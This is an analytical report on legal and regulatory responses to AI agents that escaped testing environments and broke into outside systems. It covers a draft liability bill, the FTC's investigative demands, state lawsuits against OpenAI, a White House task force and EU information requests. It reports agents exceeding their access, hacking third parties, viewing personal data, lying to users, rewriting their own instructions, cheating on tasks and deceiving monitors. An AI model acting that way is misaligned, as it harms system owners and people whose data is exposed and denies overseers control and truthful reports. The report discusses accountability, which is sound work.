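The first rule, at least as MeriTalk summarizes it, has a drafting problem because it attributes recklessness, which is a state of mind, to the agent. If judges read the bill that way, they would have to decide whether software can consciously ignore a risk. The bill would work better if the rule required recklessness by the deployer or user.

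The second rule is close to negligence, although Hawley talked about paying for whatever you break. OpenAI would have had trouble denying that it knew its agents could hack, since ExploitGym existed to measure that ability, so the dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable. The rule's wording is almost the same as that of Ferguson's Rytr test, but it concerns what a developer knows about its product rather than what a supplier knew about its customer. Making such carelessness a crime is a bigger step, and Murphy said it could mean prison for the heads of AI companies. The bill's prospects look poor because President Trump has repeatedly rejected proposals for more AI regulation.

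The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended acts against third parties. The Medicare, RubyGems and Hugging Face break-ins fit that description, and the Act would remove the defence that nobody intended them. This isn't necessarily strict liability, because a law can cover unintended acts and still excuse a developer that took reasonable care. The distinction might make little difference to OpenAI, given the warnings its staff had in May and June. It would matter a great deal to a developer that had fixed every security flaw it knew about and whose agent then found a new one. Under strict liability that developer would bear the loss, which would fall on the owner of the hacked system if reasonable care were a defence.

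## The FTC investigation and the state lawsuits

While Congress debated new standards, the FTC and several states had already begun using existing laws. On 30 September 2026, five days after Ferguson spoke in Austin, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. The New York Post had first reported the investigation earlier that day. The Associated Press (2026) reported that a spokesperson declined to say more. A senior official told ABC News that the inquiry concerned unfair or deceptive acts, which Section 5 bans (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

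### When the investigation began

The press gave several start dates for the investigation. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, wrote that it had been under way for weeks, while the Associated Press, citing the Post, said "months". CBS News reported in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* that the agency opened it in the summer. Walker also wrote that it began before 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Reuters reported the same, according to NDTV Profit. These accounts are compatible, since 21 July was ten weeks before the FTC confirmed the investigation. If they are all accurate, the investigation began in June or the first three weeks of July.

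That is the best available answer, but it isn't certain. None of these reports attributes the start date to a named official, and they may all rely on the Post's reporting. They also date the start relative to OpenAI's disclosure, not Hugging Face's. Hugging Face had announced the break-in five days before OpenAI's disclosure, without knowing who was behind it, so the FTC could have opened its investigation in response to that earlier announcement.

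Ferguson already had an investigation open when he told the Austin audience what audit trails had shown. But the FTC didn't demand the companies' documents until 19 days after his speech, so those documents can't have been his source. If he had seen any records himself, a company had probably handed them over voluntarily.

### What the FTC demanded

On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

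The marketing materials would let the FTC compare what the companies promised with what they did, as a deception case requires. The documents on incidents and safeguards could show what staff knew and when, a subject OpenAI kept out of the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. The request for privacy policies suggests the FTC is also looking at matters that have little to do with agents.

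Anthropic confirmed the demand in the prospectus for its share sale, published on 26 October, and disclosed that four of its models had broken out of their test environments and reached outside systems. Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* that one of them took administrator control of a third party's system and viewed one person's personal data. Viewing one person's data falls far short of substantial injury to consumers, but it is closer to it than viewing the aggregated figures in the Medicare portal.

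On the same day, an FTC spokesperson told Curi that the agency had sent demands for Anthropic executives to testify. The spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had also received demands, but did not name the companies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* had reported earlier that the agency planned to question top executives at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

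The FTC is also expected to examine METR, the non-profit evaluator whose researchers helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The agency is more likely to want evidence from METR than to suspect it of endangering people, because METR's researchers have read OpenAI's transcripts and seen non-public information from other AI companies. NDTV Profit's summary, however, gives the reason as "potential consumer risks". The FTC has said it will send demands to more organisations, but the reports don't confirm that METR has received one.

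Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered reporters' requests for comment on 30 September. The fullest response from either is in Anthropic's prospectus, where the company warns investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes the company's warning that its views on AI safety could expose it to "disproportionate regulatory action". Curi thinks the administration's focus on Anthropic during the investigation appears to support this warning, and she points out that the testimony demands went out on the day the company was pitching its shares to investors. The timing was awkward for Anthropic, but the FTC had sent document demands to both companies on the same day, and it also wanted to question people other than Anthropic's executives.

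### How a civil investigative demand works

Section 20 of the FTC Act lets the agency demand documents, written answers or testimony before it has sued anyone. The commissioners must first vote for a resolution that allows such demands on a given subject, and then any one commissioner can sign them. In November 2023 the FTC adopted a resolution, meant to last ten years, that covers products and services that use AI or claim to. If the agency relied on that resolution in October, Ferguson could have signed the demands without a new vote.

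To issue a demand, the FTC needs only a reason to believe that the recipient may have material relevant to a possible violation. A demand is therefore not a finding of wrongdoing, and the recipient may be only a witness. The demand must describe the conduct under investigation and name the law that may apply.

A recipient that objects to a demand must first meet FTC staff and try to agree on a narrower one. If that fails, it can petition the commissioners to limit or cancel the demand, usually within 20 days of receiving it. For the October demands, the deadline would have been about 3 November unless the agency allowed more time. The commissioners who authorised the investigation also rule on the petition. They normally publish both the petition and the ruling, which gives a company that wants to keep the subject of the investigation private a reason not to file.

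The FTC can't punish a company for refusing a demand for information. It has to ask a federal judge to order compliance, and the company is in contempt of court only if it disobeys that order. Judges usually side with the agency if the subject is within its powers, the demand is reasonably clear and the material is relevant. They also tend to postpone disputes about whether the law covers a company's conduct until the agency has finished investigating. OpenAI would therefore probably still have to answer if it argued that internal research isn't commerce.

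Executives ordered to testify answer questions from FTC staff under oath, in private and with a lawyer beside them. CBS News wrongly reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the FTC was compelling the companies to testify "before Congress". Congressional committees hold their own hearings and issue their own subpoenas.

When the staff finish investigating, they can close the case, negotiate a settlement or recommend a lawsuit. The FTC can sue only if a majority of the participating commissioners find reason to believe that the company broke the law and that a case would serve the public interest. The company can then contest the allegations. At the start of October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

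### The states

State attorneys general can enforce their states' consumer protection laws without the FTC's permission. On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced that a coalition of 15 states was demanding answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) attributes the attack to the company, saying OpenAI "unleashed" a model that then got into several networks.

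In *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), the attorneys general wrote that the agents' goal was to steal an answer key. The outside investigators later corrected this account. The attorneys general also wrote that OpenAI didn't know its agents were loose until after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. They told OpenAI to stop all such tests until it could show it could run them responsibly.

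Alabama went further on 21 August, when its attorney general announced a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

#### Eight lawsuits in October

On 14 October, the day of the FTC's demands, eight states sued OpenAI. The Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) lists them as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. McLaughlin's *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice* (2026) also gives the number as eight but names only seven, omitting West Virginia. Including Florida, which had sued in June, would bring the total to nine.

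Each attorney general sued in their own state's court (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*), although the suits are often called a multistate action. Eight judges could therefore reach different results on much the same allegations.

The lawsuits are mostly about ChatGPT's conversations with children and other vulnerable people. The states accuse OpenAI of marketing the chatbot as safe when it gave dangerous medical advice and coached users to harm themselves or others. They cite the agents as further evidence that OpenAI put revenue ahead of safety. One complaint describes "cyberhacking agents" that broke into other companies, lied to users and wrote new mission instructions for themselves, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*.

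Ferguson would presumably dislike that description, because software that writes its own instructions sounds like something with a will of its own. But the states still use it to blame OpenAI, arguing that the company could foresee the danger and misled people about its safety testing. Idaho lists "disturbing cyberattacks" among the harms it attributes to OpenAI's reckless behaviour.

The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. They also want judges to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that they are aligned with human values, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Such a ban goes far beyond anything Ferguson is publicly known to have sought. It would also be very hard to enforce, since a judge would have to decide which values count and how a company proves that a model has them.

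OpenAI's spokesman Eric Porterfield told McLaughlin that the company had built "industry-leading, age-specific protections" and would add more, but that no system could be perfect. OpenAI said of the agents that it was reviewing its models' misaligned activity and had found nothing comparable to the July attack. The second statement responds to the suggestion that worse incidents are still hidden, but not to the claim that OpenAI should have foreseen the July attack.

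#### California

California's suit of 16 November is much more directly about agents. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it in San Francisco against OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed defendants whom the state may identify later. He brings two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). One is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other is for public nuisance, meaning harm or interference that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people.

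In his pleading, Bonta treats the break-ins as OpenAI's own conduct, starting with its staff's decisions. He says the July attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in an environment with known kinds of weakness and without proper oversight. On this account, OpenAI had done all or nearly all of the wrong before any agent reached Hugging Face. His claim that the attack was foreseeable also addresses the main defence that California's Assembly Bill 316 leaves open to developers, that nobody could have expected what the AI did.

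In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. His dismissal of rogue AI resembles Ferguson's view, but the two officials disagree about the facts. Ferguson said the agents had done what someone told them to do, while Bonta alleges that OpenAI built models that "fail to follow instructions", cheat on tasks and try to deceive the people monitoring them, as quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

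Bonta's deception claim depends on the models having disobeyed instructions. If OpenAI told the public that its safety measures worked while it knew its models were ignoring instructions, its statements were misleading. If the agents had done as they were told, Bonta would need to find a different false statement. California can therefore hold the company responsible while rejecting Ferguson's description of what happened, and the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack support Bonta's version.

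The nuisance claim looks harder to win. The state argues that unsafe testing could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than it benefits society. That is a reasonable argument about risk, but most of the known victims were particular companies and agencies. OpenAI will surely argue that separate break-ins are not an injury to the public at large. No court has ruled on either claim.

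The state wants court orders changing OpenAI's practices, the return of money gained through unfair competition, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted each of the roughly 80 incidents in the complaint as one violation, the two named companies would owe:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

The penalty would hardly affect OpenAI. If the judge instead counted violations by the number of Californians who received the misleading statements, a million violations would cost each company $2.5 billion.

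OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that all the leading developers have found (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. His complaint is risky as a defence, because OpenAI can hardly say it was surprised if every major laboratory knows that its agents may do this, though it may be a fair criticism of enforcement policy.

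### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, President Trump announced a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Ferguson is another of its leaders, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. He therefore runs an investigation of the AI companies while helping to lead a group whose stated purpose includes keeping America ahead in AI. In his task force role, he reports to the president and the White House chief of staff.

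Clayton has been plainer than Ferguson about who should answer for an agent. On 17 October, he said of AI that hacks websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," as quoted in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). "Your product" points to the developer, while Ferguson's "whoever wields a tool" could mean a customer. An enforcer would also have trouble reconciling Clayton's position with the Rytr decision in every case, since he set no condition on who gave the instructions.

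He was responding partly to Anthropic's disclosure that its agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. The Force told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems. It also issued a statement that companies must report incidents and fix them without delay. It said it would not tolerate late reports, but the Polish broadcaster RMF FM noted in RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* that it specified no penalties.

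For now, powerful officials are demanding reporting, but no general legal rule requires it. Clayton said the Force was considering making it mandatory. The Force has 120 days to send the president its recommendations, so they would be due on 1 February 2027 if the count started with the announcement. Another of the Force's leaders, Scott Kupor, wants the government to check safety claims itself. "We're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies," he said in an interview reported in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

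### The EU's questions

The European Union's AI Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those providers, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In some of them, it asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models already on the market. Like an FTC demand, such a request comes before any finding of wrongdoing. The Commission can fine a company for a false or misleading answer.

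Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in Lisbon that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions on 6 November. The office asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. She said both companies had been filing reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

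Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules don't apply during a test, but says they do once a model gets out and affects the European market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example. That reading makes practical sense, but it means a company could come under the Act because its containment failed, even if it never decided to release the model.

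The article's headline prematurely announces an investigation. On 5 December the European Commission said it had only requested information and was still assessing the answers. The Greek site Newsit reports in *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* that Bloomberg's sources expect the Commission to open formal investigations in December or January. Fines could reach 3 per cent of a company's annual sales.

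### Whether enforcement discourages disclosure

Much of what enforcers know about these incidents came from the companies. One objection to punishing companies for what they report is that they will report less. California's case gives this objection some force. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The number comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these were the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's complaint also cites OpenAI's published finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Company lawyers who read the complaint may well advise against publishing similar findings.

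Enforcers can reply that late disclosure is part of their complaint. OpenAI waited a month to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach, and it acknowledged the RubyGems attack only after outside researchers had traced it. Ignoring such delays would do little to encourage earlier reporting. The reply is weaker for Hugging Face, because OpenAI went public a day after finding the stolen credentials. The attorneys general's letter in that case mainly concerns a failure to notice the incident, rather than late disclosure.

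A company's incentive to report an incident depends on how likely outsiders are to discover it anyway. Suppose that reporting promptly costs the company $10 million in legal trouble, and that outsiders would discover a hidden incident one time in five. Hiding it is then cheaper on average unless discovery costs the company more than $50 million. The real chance of discovery may be lower than one in five, because the owners of the Medicare portal noticed nothing. A regulator can encourage reporting by treating prompt reports more leniently or punishing concealment more severely. It can also demand the records, as the FTC has done, which makes a hidden incident more likely to be discovered.

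The objection is a poor reason not to investigate, but it does justify caution about the number 80. A company that searches its logs thoroughly will find more incidents than one that barely looks, so a prosecutor who treats the count as a measure of guilt penalises the search. The companies can fairly ask for credit for disclosure, since both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer incidents before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

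A confidential reporting scheme that NASA runs for American aviation is a possible model. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, though the scheme doesn't protect anyone who has committed a crime or had an accident. A version for AI companies could protect those that promptly report minor escapes and exclude serious break-ins.

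Such a scheme would also need to require companies to check what their agents do. Virkkunen said companies sometimes don't know what their own agents have been doing, and the Medicare breach is an example. If the deadline runs only from the day a company discovers an incident, a company can avoid it by not checking its logs.
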